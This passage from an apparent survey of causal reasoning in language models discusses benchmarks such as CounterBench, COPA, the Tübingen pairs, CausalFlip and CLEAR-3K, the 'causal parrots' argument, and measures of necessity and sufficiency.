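Exactly half of CounterBench's correct answers are yes, both within each type of question and at each level of difficulty. GPT-4o mini and two other models scored exactly 50% on four of the five types by always giving the same answer. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3 evidently gave one answer to nearly every question. It got 125 or 126 of the 250 questions right on each of those four types, and random guessing would come that close to half on all four only about once in two thousand tries. With a different prompt, it got 74% right.

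The wording of the questions may encourage this. X can cause V1 even if V1 sometimes happens without X. For example, a fire sets off a smoke alarm, but so does burnt toast. To conclude that Y would not occur without X, the solver has to assume that the listed causes are the only ones. CLadder's stories explicitly rule out unmentioned causes, but CounterBench's templates do not.

Questions in which two events "together" cause a third are also ambiguous. In one conditional example, X and V1 together cause V2, which leads to Y, and V1 has occurred. Without X, Y would not occur if V2 needs both causes, but it would still occur if either cause is enough. The first reading is more natural, though a model that adopted the second would get a whole group of questions wrong even if it reasoned correctly from that reading.

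These problems matter for the transfer test, in which Clarke and colleagues found that frontier models did no better than guessing on CounterBench. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and five other recent models on the same benchmark and got scores between 76.7% and 85.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, compared with about 50% in Clarke and colleagues' test, which asked for a one-word answer. With this many questions, a gap of more than 30 points is too large to be random variation, so the cause must be the prompt, the settings or the grading. The transfer test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5's causal reasoning works only on CLadder.

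The higher scores also call for caution. Four of the six don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,200, so Wang and colleagues probably left out some questions or responses. CounterBench has also been public since 2025, and the random forest reached 79.1% on it without a causal graph. GPT-5.5's score of 84% shows that it can produce most of the expected answers, but not how it does so.

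### Where open-ended answers break down

For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang and colleagues gathered 611 candidate questions from websites such as xkcd's *What If?* and AlternateHistory, and kept 220. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 history and society, and 28 both. Models answered in ordinary prose, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers in two ways.

For the process score, GPT-5.4 split each answer into claims, drew a graph of the causal links between them, and checked each link against the answer's text. The score is the share of links that the text clearly supports. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer covered the main mechanisms and acknowledged uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two, out of 100.

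Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60. A "causal gap" is a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed effect. "Premise drift" means that the answer departs from the supposition, for example by slipping back into the actual world. The columns for these faults give the percentage of each model's weak answers that had them:

| | Process | Rubric | Final | Causal gap | Premise drift |
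|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 49.3 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 70.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 59.9 | 38.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 38.6 |

Causal gaps were the most common fault for every model. In terms of the three steps, the models could usually change the cause but had trouble recomputing its effects. Many weak answers also stopped partway through a long chain of consequences (37% to 55%) or failed to explain how a change would produce its effect (19% to 57%).

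GPT-5.5's final score of 64.6 is not the percentage of questions it got right. The grading instructions tell GPT-5.4 to reject a link by default, to choose the lower of two ratings when in doubt, and not to fill in steps from common knowledge. An answer that leaves an obvious step to the reader therefore loses points. A false claim may still pass the process check if the answer states it clearly. People who checked the graphs judged about one link in ten to be wrong, which could lower the score of even an excellent answer. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, scored 40.8, only 24 points below GPT-5.5, the best model.

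The rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves. The six models ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader. The final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings, compared with 0.94 between human raters. The rankings also largely match a general index of model ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94, whereas the CounterBench results had a correlation of only 0.37 with that index. With six models these figures are rough, but they suggest that success on open-ended questions depends a lot on general knowledge and clear explanation.

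Wang and colleagues report that history and society are generally harder for the models than science and technology. GPT-5.5's process score was 57.4 in history and society and 72.8 in science and technology. With the CoIn prompt, the two scores were nearly equal, at 69.6 and 69.2, and with the CausalCoT prompt, GPT-5.5 scored higher in history and society, at 68.3 against 64.0. GPT-5.5 may therefore have understood the historical questions about as well as the scientific ones, but spelled out its reasoning less fully unless prompted. The overall gains were small, at 2.6 points from CausalCoT and 1.4 from CoIn.

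### Necessity and sufficiency

Counterfactuals also provide a way to measure how strongly a cause is tied to its effect. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to cases where both occurred, and is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to cases where neither occurred, and is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect:

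PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X=1, Y=1)

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X=0, Y=0)

As before, Y(0) is the outcome without the cause and Y(1) is the outcome with it. The one-third chance that the drug changed a severely ill patient's outcome was a probability of necessity.

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, used these quantities to compare what GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered about actual and imagined cases. One of their problems concerns the numbers from 1 to 400 and the rule that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. The factual question might be whether 10 is divisible by 6. The counterfactual question is whether 10 would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3, and by the rule the answer is yes, because 10 is even. (No number could really change in this way, so the question tests whether a model can follow a rule under an impossible supposition.)

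If X is divisibility by 3 and Y is divisibility by 6, X never prevents Y. In that situation, PN and PS follow from the observed and interventional probabilities. Of the 400 numbers, 66 are divisible by 6 and 267 are not divisible by 3, so:

PN = [P(Y=1) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))] ÷ P(X=1, Y=1) = (0.165 − 0) ÷ 0.165 = 1

PS = [P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1)] ÷ P(X=0, Y=0) = (0.5 − 0.165) ÷ 0.6675 = 0.50

Divisibility by 3 is always necessary for divisibility by 6, but it is sufficient only for even numbers. González and Nori used three models' answers to calculate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 for necessity and 0.505 for sufficiency. GPT-3.5 was almost perfect on factual questions about the numbers up to 50 but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong. On two harder problems, about sums of even and odd numbers and about sharing sweets, none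 of the three models came close to the true values of both probabilities.

González and Nori argue that a plain error rate would make the models look better than they are. When they corrupted 5% of the correct counterfactual answers, the estimate of PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. This follows from the formula. If 5% of the answers under do(X=0) are wrongly yes, PN becomes (0.165 − 0.05) ÷ 0.165 = 0.70, and with 20% it becomes −0.21, which isn't a valid probability. The effect is this large because multiples of 6 are rare. The same number of mistakes would lower PN less in a problem with a more common outcome, so a poor PN doesn't necessarily mean a poor grasp of the rule. A good PN can also be misleading, since GPT-2's answers on the sums gave an accurate PN but a poor PS.

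Later studies extended the method to more natural problems. Xu and colleagues applied it to GSM8K by turning a condition and an outcome in each problem into yes-or-no variables. OpenAI's o1 was the most consistent with the true values, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models were among the least consistent. In a separate study by Maasch and colleagues, cited by Clarke and colleagues, o1 was the only model whose performance didn't decline as the causal problems became more complex. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests necessity and sufficiency with simulated datasets, and reports that models often call a cause necessary when another cause could have produced the same effect. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the measures to a model's written reasoning. A step counts as necessary if replacing it with a different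 one would have kept the model from reaching the correct answer.

The formulas for the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) fail if the cause sometimes prevents the effect. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that observations and experiments together don't determine either quantity in that case. *WorldKernel* (2026) describes a small test of whether a language model accounts for this. In a randomised trial, 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. If the treatment never does harm, 50 of every 70 treated patients who recovered would have recovered anyway, so PN is 20 ÷ 70, or 0.286. If a patient's outcome with the treatment is unrelated to their outcome without it, PN is 0.50. The data fit both assumptions, and PN could be as high as 50 ÷ 70, or 0.714.

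Anthropic's Claude received the full data and answered 0.40 all five times. The correct answer is that the probability of necessity (PN) lies between 0.286 and 0.714, and that the trial can't narrow it further. *WorldKernel* attributes Claude's answer to assuming that the two outcomes are unrelated, but that assumption gives 0.50. If the treatment never does harm, 0.40 is the probability of sufficiency, so Claude may have answered the wrong question. In that case, of every 50 patients who would not recover untreated, 20 would recover with treatment. One question asked five times is very little evidence, but it tests whether a model recognizes that the data give only a range. CLadder and CounterBench can't test this because they accept only yes or no.

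## Why do language models do well on everyday causal judgments?

Language models could answer simple questions about everyday causes well before they could handle formal ones. In 2023, GPT-4 did barely better on Corr2Cause than giving the same answer every time, yet it picked the right cause or effect in about nine out of ten everyday examples. One explanation is that the models learned the everyday answers from text people had already written.

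### Choosing the more plausible cause

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is a set of 1,000 questions from 2011. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or two possible effects, and the solver picks the more plausible one. For example, if the pavement was wet, the solver might have to choose whether it had rained or the shops had just opened.

*Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (Ma, 2024) collects early scores on COPA. The original GPT-3 got 50% right, no better than guessing, while GPT-3.5-turbo got 92% and GPT-4 got 90%. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, people scored 95.8%, and GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 100% on samples of 100 questions, so COPA is now too easy to tell the best models apart.

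Other causal questions in ordinary language are harder. These are further results from the same comparison, in per cent, for models that saw no worked examples:

| Test | Task | GPT-4o | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 100 | 100 | 95.8 |
| CRASS | Say what would have happened if one thing had been different | 95 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| e-CARE | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 85 | 80 | 92.0 |
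| Neuropathic pain | Judge causal claims about nerve damage and pain | 56 | 56 | 97.7 |
| CRAB | Judge how strongly one event contributed to another, using long texts | 33 | 40 | 98.7 |

The samples are so small that a gap of a few points means little, but the models are clearly far behind people on the last two tests. The medical claims use specialist terms, and CRAB describes events with several causes of different strengths. The usual claim that models do well on "everyday causal judgments" is therefore about short questions on familiar things.

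Reasoning models have no clear advantage on these tests, although they do much better than conventional models on CLadder. A formal procedure can even lower scores. COPA questions require no calculation, and when Yu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the CausalCoT prompt, which asks for a causal graph and a formula, its COPA score fell from 89.8% to 49.0%.

Scores also depend on the question format. On COPA, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 92% when choosing between two options but 66% when answering yes or no, and GPT-4 fell from 90% to 80%. Part of the drop may come from the questions, because the less plausible option can still be a possible cause. But Zhao and colleagues also report that GPT models tend to identify causal relations where there are none. They suggest that this comes from the training text, in which writers often say that one event led to another but rarely that two events were unrelated.

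### Which of two variables is the cause?

In pairwise causal discovery, the solver gets two variables and decides which one causes the other. The standard test is the Tübingen collection of 108 cause-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature. It was built for statistical algorithms, which receive two unlabeled columns of measurements.

Algorithms have difficulty telling whether A causes B or B causes A. The graphs A → B and B → A belong to the same Markov equivalence class, so correlations cannot distinguish them. According to *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024), an algorithm can find the direction only by making strong assumptions about the noise in the data.

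Suppose X is 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss, and Y is X plus the result of a second toss, also 0 or 1. If we predict Y from X, the part left over is the second toss, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y instead, the best guess is Y ÷ 2. This is right when Y is 0 or 2 but off by a half when Y is 1, so the size of the error depends on Y. An algorithm that assumes noise is independent of the cause will therefore conclude that X causes Y. If both X and the noise followed a bell curve, the method could not tell the two directions apart.

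A language model usually gets the names of the variables and no measurements. Anyone who knows that mountains are cold can tell from the names "altitude" and "temperature" that altitude affects temperature, and that cooling a town will not raise its altitude. Without the names, the model would have no basis for an answer, just as an algorithm that infers causes from measurements would have none without the measurements.

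Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 got 97% of the Tübingen directions right (96% according to Yu and colleagues), more than the best statistical methods. A later version of the survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022) also lists their results of 92% on counterfactual questions, 20 percentage points above earlier systems, and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short stories. The counterfactual questions came from CRASS, where a typical item states one event and asks what would have happened without it. Zhao and colleagues consider CRASS too simple to show a robust ability.

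These results impressed researchers because the language models beat algorithms designed for the task. But in the Tübingen comparison, the language models had the variables' names while the algorithms had measurements, so the result shows that names are a better guide to causal direction than measurements, at least for these pairs. This is useful in practice because investigators normally know their variables' names. Ma describes a system that combined a language model's suggestions with statistical methods and outperformed either alone.

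The Tübingen collection has weaknesses as a test. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that the collection's creators do not guarantee that all of its answers are correct. It also objects to pairs such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. A solver needs no knowledge of cows to see that protein cannot change the date. GPT-4 had probably also seen the collection during training. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports Kıcıman and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could fill in 61% of the rest of a Tübingen data table after seeing part of it.

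### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues start from a puzzle. Pearl's ladder implies that observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions. A language model learns only from observed text, yet it often answers questions about interventions correctly. They resolve the puzzle in four steps:

1. Nobody can work out the effects of interventions from observations without causal assumptions.
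2. Text contains such assumptions, because people write down what they have learned about causes.
3. A model that learns to predict text learns which of these statements go with which questions.
4. It can therefore give correct causal answers by learning correlations between sentences, without working out any causal relation from data about the world.

One of their examples is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. National wealth is a plausible confounder. In a simplified version, three fair coin tosses determine whether each country is rich, likes chocolate and has talent. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and likes chocolate, and it has many laureates if it is rich and has talent. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making every country eat more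 chocolate would leave the overall share with many laureates at a quarter.

Someone who had only the figures for chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates might expect that eating more chocolate would produce more laureates. But a person who had read that wealth explains both would know that it wouldn't, even without seeing any figures on wealth. Zečević and colleagues call a causal model of facts like this one a "meta" structural causal model (SCM). Its variables are facts about another SCM, so observing them can answer questions about interventions in that other SCM.

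The four steps show that a model could answer causal questions this way. Zečević and colleagues go further and conjecture that this is the only way language models ever get them right. On this view, a model is a "causal parrot" that answers correctly only when the fact was in the training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, similarly think that language models may be good at explaining known causal relations but are not good causal reasoners.

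Proving the conjecture would require tracing the causal facts in the training data and showing that they were the best available answers during training. Zečević and colleagues consider this close to impossible, so they tested only whether models give the known facts. They asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models about every pair of variables in several small causal graphs. The results were mixed, and rewording a question could change the graph built from a model's answers. On five of the graphs, GPT-4's average F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. They concluded that the models were "even weak 'causal parrots'". But the models' frequent failure to repeat known facts does not show that their correct answers come from repetition.

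### Does practice in the training data explain the scores?

Feng and colleagues tested the idea more directly with two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text is public. They counted how often the text stated each causal relation and compared the counts with the models' answers. OLMo's training text contains the phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across both models' training text, exact statements of correct relations were on average 12 times as common as those of incorrect relations.

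When Feng and colleagues grouped relations by frequency, the correlation between the number of statements and average accuracy on full causal graphs was 0.85 for OLMo but only 0.40 for BLOOM. Both models were less confident in a correct relation when a larger share of the statements in the text reversed cause and effect.

The correlation could have a confounder, because people write more about obvious causes, and obvious causes may be easier to identify for other reasons. To control the frequency directly, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between things with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into documents between zero and 1,000 times, and trained OLMo on the result. Accuracy again rose with the number of statements, with a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that repetition improves a model's answers. But OLMo and BLOOM have only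 about 7 billion parameters each, and a larger model may need fewer repetitions or get more answers by inference.

Correct answers to causal questions count against the stronger conjecture only if the relevant facts could not have been in the model's training data. Zečević and colleagues included some questions like this. Given a list such as "A causes B, B causes C", GPT-4 correctly answered all 20 questions about what causes what, as well as all six questions about invented things called quabs, blaongs and wahrgs. GPT-3 got nine of the 20 right and none of the six. Zečević and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have trained on their questions, since an earlier version of the paper was already public. But this cannot explain reasoning models' correct answers to new CLadder questions, including those with nonsense words.

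The training text also states general rules, such as that causes form chains, and includes worked solutions to causal problems. A defender of the conjecture could cite these, but a person who applies a textbook rule to a new case is reasoning. If applying a rule this way also counts as parroting, the conjecture no longer separates recitation from reasoning. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that stored statements explain most of the success on COPA and the Tübingen pairs.

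### Is second-hand knowledge still knowledge?

Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from teachers, doctors or cigarette packets rather than by analysing the data. Philosophers call this knowledge from testimony. If a language model learned its causal facts from reliable text, their second-hand origin alone does not show that it lacks causal knowledge.

Zečević and colleagues concede part of this. They say that the source of a causal fact does not matter when judging whether a model can answer a particular question, and that people also recall that it is colder at higher altitudes without consulting measurements. Their objection concerns understanding, which they associate with learning from the measurements themselves. They argue that reading an article about the result leaves this out.

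That standard is too high, because most human understanding of science would not meet it. A better test is what someone can do with a fact after learning it. A person who understands why altitude affects temperature can predict that a heated room on a mountain will be warm. Remembering the original sentence is not enough to make that prediction, and neither COPA nor the Tübingen pairs test this ability. Feng and colleagues give a similar example, in which monsoon rain floods a city with poor drains but light rain does not flood a city with good ones. They found that context changed the models' judgments in much the same way as people's, which suggests that the models had learned more than a list of causes and effects.

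Testimony also includes false causal claims, and a model that learns from how often claims appear may pick up a popular mistake. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) accepts that language models are good at identifying causal pairs from text, but argues that their answers should never decide whether a causal relation exists or which way it runs. This rule is sensible for new research, where the text cannot yet contain the answer, but less convincing for well-established facts, which people routinely look up.

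### How people and models judge two causes of one effect

If language models learned their causal judgments from human writing, they might also have learned human mistakes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder tested this in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) by asking more than 20 models to make the same 11 judgments that 48 New York University students had made in an earlier experiment.

All 11 questions concerned a collider, in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. The cover stories were about the economy, the weather and society. Each question gave the state of some of the variables and asked how likely another was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions gave no information about how common the causes were or how strongly they acted, so no single number is correct, but a consistent reasoner's answers should follow certain patterns.

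The earlier example of the car with a flat battery or an empty tank has the same structure. If we know that the car won't start, learning that the tank is empty should make a flat battery less likely, which is called explaining away. If we don't know whether the car starts, learning about the tank shouldn't change the probability of a flat battery, because the two causes are independent.

Dettki and colleagues measure explaining away as the drop in the probability of one cause when the other turns out to be present:

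EA = P(C₁=1 | E=1, C₂=0) − P(C₁=1 | E=1, C₂=1)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the causes and E is the effect. The students' score was only about 0.1. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same 11 judgments, found that 27 of 30 models showed some explaining away and 24 showed more than people did. Most models also respected the independence of the causes, whereas the students let one cause affect their estimate of the other. Both groups judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present.

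So the models mostly avoided two well-known human biases, but they do not avoid all human biases. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) describes another experiment in which people judged the link from C to B to be stronger when it was part of a chain A → C → B than when C caused both A and B. Language models showed the same pattern when the setting that controls the randomness of their answers was high enough.

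### Are the models better, or just more literal?

To compare the assumptions behind the answers, Dettki and colleagues fitted a small causal model to each set of judgments. It gives each cause a strength, m₁ or m₂, and adds a background rate b, the chance that the effect occurs when neither cause is present:

P(E=1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

Most language models behaved as if the stated causes were strong and little else could produce the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the extreme, with m near 1 and b near 0. The students gave more weight to causes the story did not mention.

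This difference alone could produce weak explaining away. Suppose that each fault is present half the time and that the car won't start. The table shows how likely a flat battery is for two reasoners who both calculate correctly:

| | Only the stated causes matter (m = 1, b = 0) | Other causes are common (m = 0.5, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The tank is full | 100% | 64% |
| The tank is empty | 50% | 55% |
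| Explaining away | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The second reasoner scores about the same as the students but makes no mistakes. A car can also fail to start because of a broken starter motor, so ruling out an empty tank should not make us certain that the battery is dead. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specify in their questions whether to consider unmentioned causes, and that this may explain part of the difference. The students' failure to treat the causes as independent is harder to defend, because they were told in the story that the causes were independent.

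Dettki and colleagues also fitted the causal model to 10 of the 11 judgments and used it to predict the remaining one. For several language models, the predictions were at least as accurate as they were for people. This shows that these language models' answers were consistent with a single causal model, but not whether the networks contain one, particularly as the prompt had described the graph.

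### Random names, irrelevant text and more reasoning

Dettki and colleagues then replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings, added irrelevant sentences, or did both. The added text was either meaningless filler or a sentence from another story, so a question about the weather might contain a remark about society. The models answered each version once with a number alone and once after reasoning step by step.

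Irrelevant text made many models less consistent, especially when the variables also had random names. It also weakened explaining away and led more models to let one cause influence their estimate of the other, though still less than the students did. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away and made the answers more consistent, most of all on questions with irrelevant text. Models that had given the stated causes little weight began to take them about as literally as humans did, or slightly more so, while some of the most literal models became slightly less literal.

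Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers varied considerably when it answered immediately but much less when it reasoned first. People answered only the original questions, so the experiment cannot show whether models or people are more easily distracted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed when random strings replaced the variable names, which stored facts about interest rates or the weather cannot explain. The prompt supplied the causal relations, and the model had to combine them with the evidence. It may have learned to do this from textbooks that discuss explaining away, but it applied the pattern to variables that no textbook mentions.

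## Do everyday causal judgments survive changed or misleading facts?

Researchers can separate remembered answers from reasoned ones by keeping a question's wording familiar while changing the right answer. For example, a story might say that a woman's stressful job keeps her from sleeping, and that the lack of sleep makes her euphoric. If the question is whether the job makes her happier, the right answer is yes, even though most of us would say that a stressful job doesn't make people happier.

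A model that relied only on stored knowledge would get nearly every question right when the story agreed with common sense and nearly every question wrong when it didn't, while one that followed the story would do about equally well in both cases. CLadder's anti-commonsense questions use the same idea and reduce models' accuracy only slightly, but they spell out causal relations that ordinary writing often leaves unclear.

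### Stories that contradict common sense

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the story about the stressful job. They released an earlier version of the paper in 2024 as *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, which all date from that year.

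Each story starts from a causal graph, usually a chain such as fatigue → accidents → injury. The model reads the story without seeing the graph and answers whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. Many of the chains come from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. A language model wrote the sentences for some of these chains, and Yamin and colleagues joined sentences from the original web pages for others.

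To find conflicts with stored knowledge, they asked the model, without any story, whether one event typically affects the other and whether such an effect would be unusual. About 5% of the relations turned out to be unusual, such as an effect of streambank erosion on prices. They then compared 100 stories that contained a conflict with 100 that didn't. Accuracy in per cent was:

| | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph drawn first |
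|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences by a language model, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Sentences by a language model, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Sentences from web pages, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from web pages, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

The model's score of 52.1% probably means that it followed the story about half the time, rather than guessing. For a conflicting pair, the answer is yes according to the story and no according to stored knowledge, so a model that ignored the story would have scored close to zero. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy by only about six points.

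Some of its wrong answers may have been sensible. One of the web-page stories follows the chain bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger. In the sentence about bad credit, "rejection" means that a lender turned down a loan, but in the sentence about anger it means an emotional injury suffered by a bully. The chain implies that bankruptcy leads to anger, but a reader could reasonably say that the text doesn't show this. The stories written by a language model are more coherent and therefore a fairer test, but a conflict still lowered accuracy on them by 33 points.

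### Drawing the graph first

In the last column of the table, the model arranged the events in a causal chain, and the researchers read the answer from the chain instead of having the model answer directly. Conflicts then made little difference. Yamin and colleagues suggest that building the chain makes the model attend to the whole story instead of relying on what it already knows about two events.

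However, the prompt made the task much easier. It specified a single chain containing all the events, which implies that every event is causally connected to every other, so the model only had to work out their order. The stories in this comparison also mention causes before their effects, so a program could have drawn a perfect graph by copying the events in order of appearance, without understanding the stories.

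Stories told backwards are better evidence of causal reasoning, because a model that only copied the order of events would reverse the causal chain. In one story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, which took place as a result of an art exhibition. The stories were clear enough that three graduate students who saw nothing else recovered the right order in over 98% of 150 samples.

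GPT-4o answered direct questions about these backward stories much less accurately than questions about stories told in causal order, especially for long chains (up to 20 events). Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. But when GPT-4o drew the graph first, the answers read from it were as accurate for backward stories as for forward ones. It could evidently work out which event caused which, but often didn't when asked directly about just two events.

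When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backward story together with the graph it had generated, the improvement disappeared. They suspect that the model went back to treating whatever comes first in the story as the cause.

Accuracy was lower on stories with forks and colliders than on simple chains, but the drop was much smaller than for stories told backward or stories that conflicted with common sense. In one story, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets (a fork), which together cause a traffic jam (a collider).

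### Similar questions with opposite answers

A model can also go wrong by answering a new question in the same way as a similar one from its training. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, built a benchmark to catch this. Each pair of questions concerns the same three events but has opposite answers:

- Will monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)
- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season? (No)

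One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get nearly every test question wrong. Other pairs use the same wording but reverse the answers, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the answer. For instance, typing practice does increase typing speed during city budget week, and city budget week doesn't increase either typing practice or typing speed.

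There are separate sets of questions for confounders, chains and colliders, with 1,000 test questions in each. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, in three ways. It learned from the answers alone, from answers with written reasoning, or from written reasoning that gradually stopped counting towards the training score, to encourage the model to carry out the steps internally. Its accuracy in per cent was:

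| | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Written reasoning, gradually phased out | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

The simpler explanation for the low scores after answer-only training is that the model learned very little from the answers. Wang and colleagues instead attribute them to the model matching questions by their meaning, but relying on such matching should have lowered the scores to well below 50%, and they stayed about where they started. The same training lowered the scores of a second small model, IBM's PowerMoE-3B, by at most 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

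The gains from written reasoning also have more than one possible explanation. The questions don't describe the causal relations, so a solver must already know that a monsoon increases umbrella sales and slows traffic. The written reasoning may have taught the model to use this knowledge. But it also describes how the events are related, and the same events reappear in the test, so the model may instead have learned the relations from it. If the reasoning for one question shows that the monsoon is a confounder, the model can infer the answer to the other question about the same events. This takes some causal inference, but much less than working out the relations from scratch.

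In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues put an irrelevant passage before the reasoning in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points with ordinary written reasoning and by 9.2 points when they gradually removed the written reasoning during training. They conclude that the second method makes the model rely less on superficial meaning. However, that method removes the earliest words first, so it removed the irrelevant passage before any of the reasoning. Its smaller drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of causal understanding.

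### True statements that explain nothing

Two statements can both be true and concern the same subject without one explaining the other. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025), in *CLEAR-3K*, collected 3,008 pairs of statements from school textbooks, exams and websites. (This is a different benchmark from CLEAR, mentioned earlier.) One biology question pairs these statements:

- **Assertion:** The cerebellum controls the coordination of movement and posture.
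- **Reason:** The medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting.

The model has to say whether the reason explains the assertion. Here both statements are true and both are about parts of the brain, but the medulla's function is not why the cerebellum coordinates movement, so the correct answer is no.

Liu and colleagues tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers that have no relation to the truth:

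MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TP + FP) × (TN + FN)]

When both statements were true, Qwen3-14B correctly accepted 938 of 1,175 valid explanations (TP) and correctly rejected 546 of 715 invalid ones (TN). It wrongly rejected 237 valid explanations (FN) and wrongly accepted 169 invalid ones (FP). Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was therefore (938 × 546 − 169 × 237) ÷ √(1,175 × 715 × 1,107 × 783), or 0.55. Four other models also scored 0.55, the highest score. The models did better when one of the statements was false. Qwen3-14B, for example, rejected 94% of those pairs.

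Larger models accepted explanations more often. Llama 3.2 1B accepted only 12% of the valid ones and rejected 87% of the invalid ones, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted 85% and rejected 64%. The larger model is clearly better overall, although it more often accepts a reason that is true but irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models use similarity of meaning in place of causal understanding. On their measure of similarity, the invalid explanations that Qwen3-14B accepted averaged 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected. The difference is small, less than half the typical spread of scores within each group. In a similar analysis of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, similarity accounted for only about 10% of the variation in errors.

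The link between similarity and errors may also have a confounder. Two statements about the same process are likely to use similar words, and judging whether one explains the other may be harder than for statements about different processes. Rewording the statements without changing their meaning would show whether the words themselves mislead the models.

CLEAR-3K also tests explanations that aren't causal. About a quarter of its questions are about mathematics. In one of them, the fact that two angles add up to 180° explains why the second is 110° if the first is 70°, but the first angle doesn't cause the second.

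### Three levels of question about one text

The benchmarks so far mostly test whether a model can recognise a causal relation. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the model can work out what follows from that relation. Each of its 4,145 texts comes with three multiple-choice questions, one for each level of the ladder of causation. Because all three questions are about the same text, differences in scores between the levels can't come from differences in the texts.

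One text describes a 58-year-old man whose blocked coronary artery has reduced the blood supply to his heart. It mentions a standard procedure for reopening such arteries and says that his heart muscle died progressively during the four hours the blockage went untreated. The questions are what caused the reduced blood supply, what will happen if doctors perform the procedure, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the initial screening.

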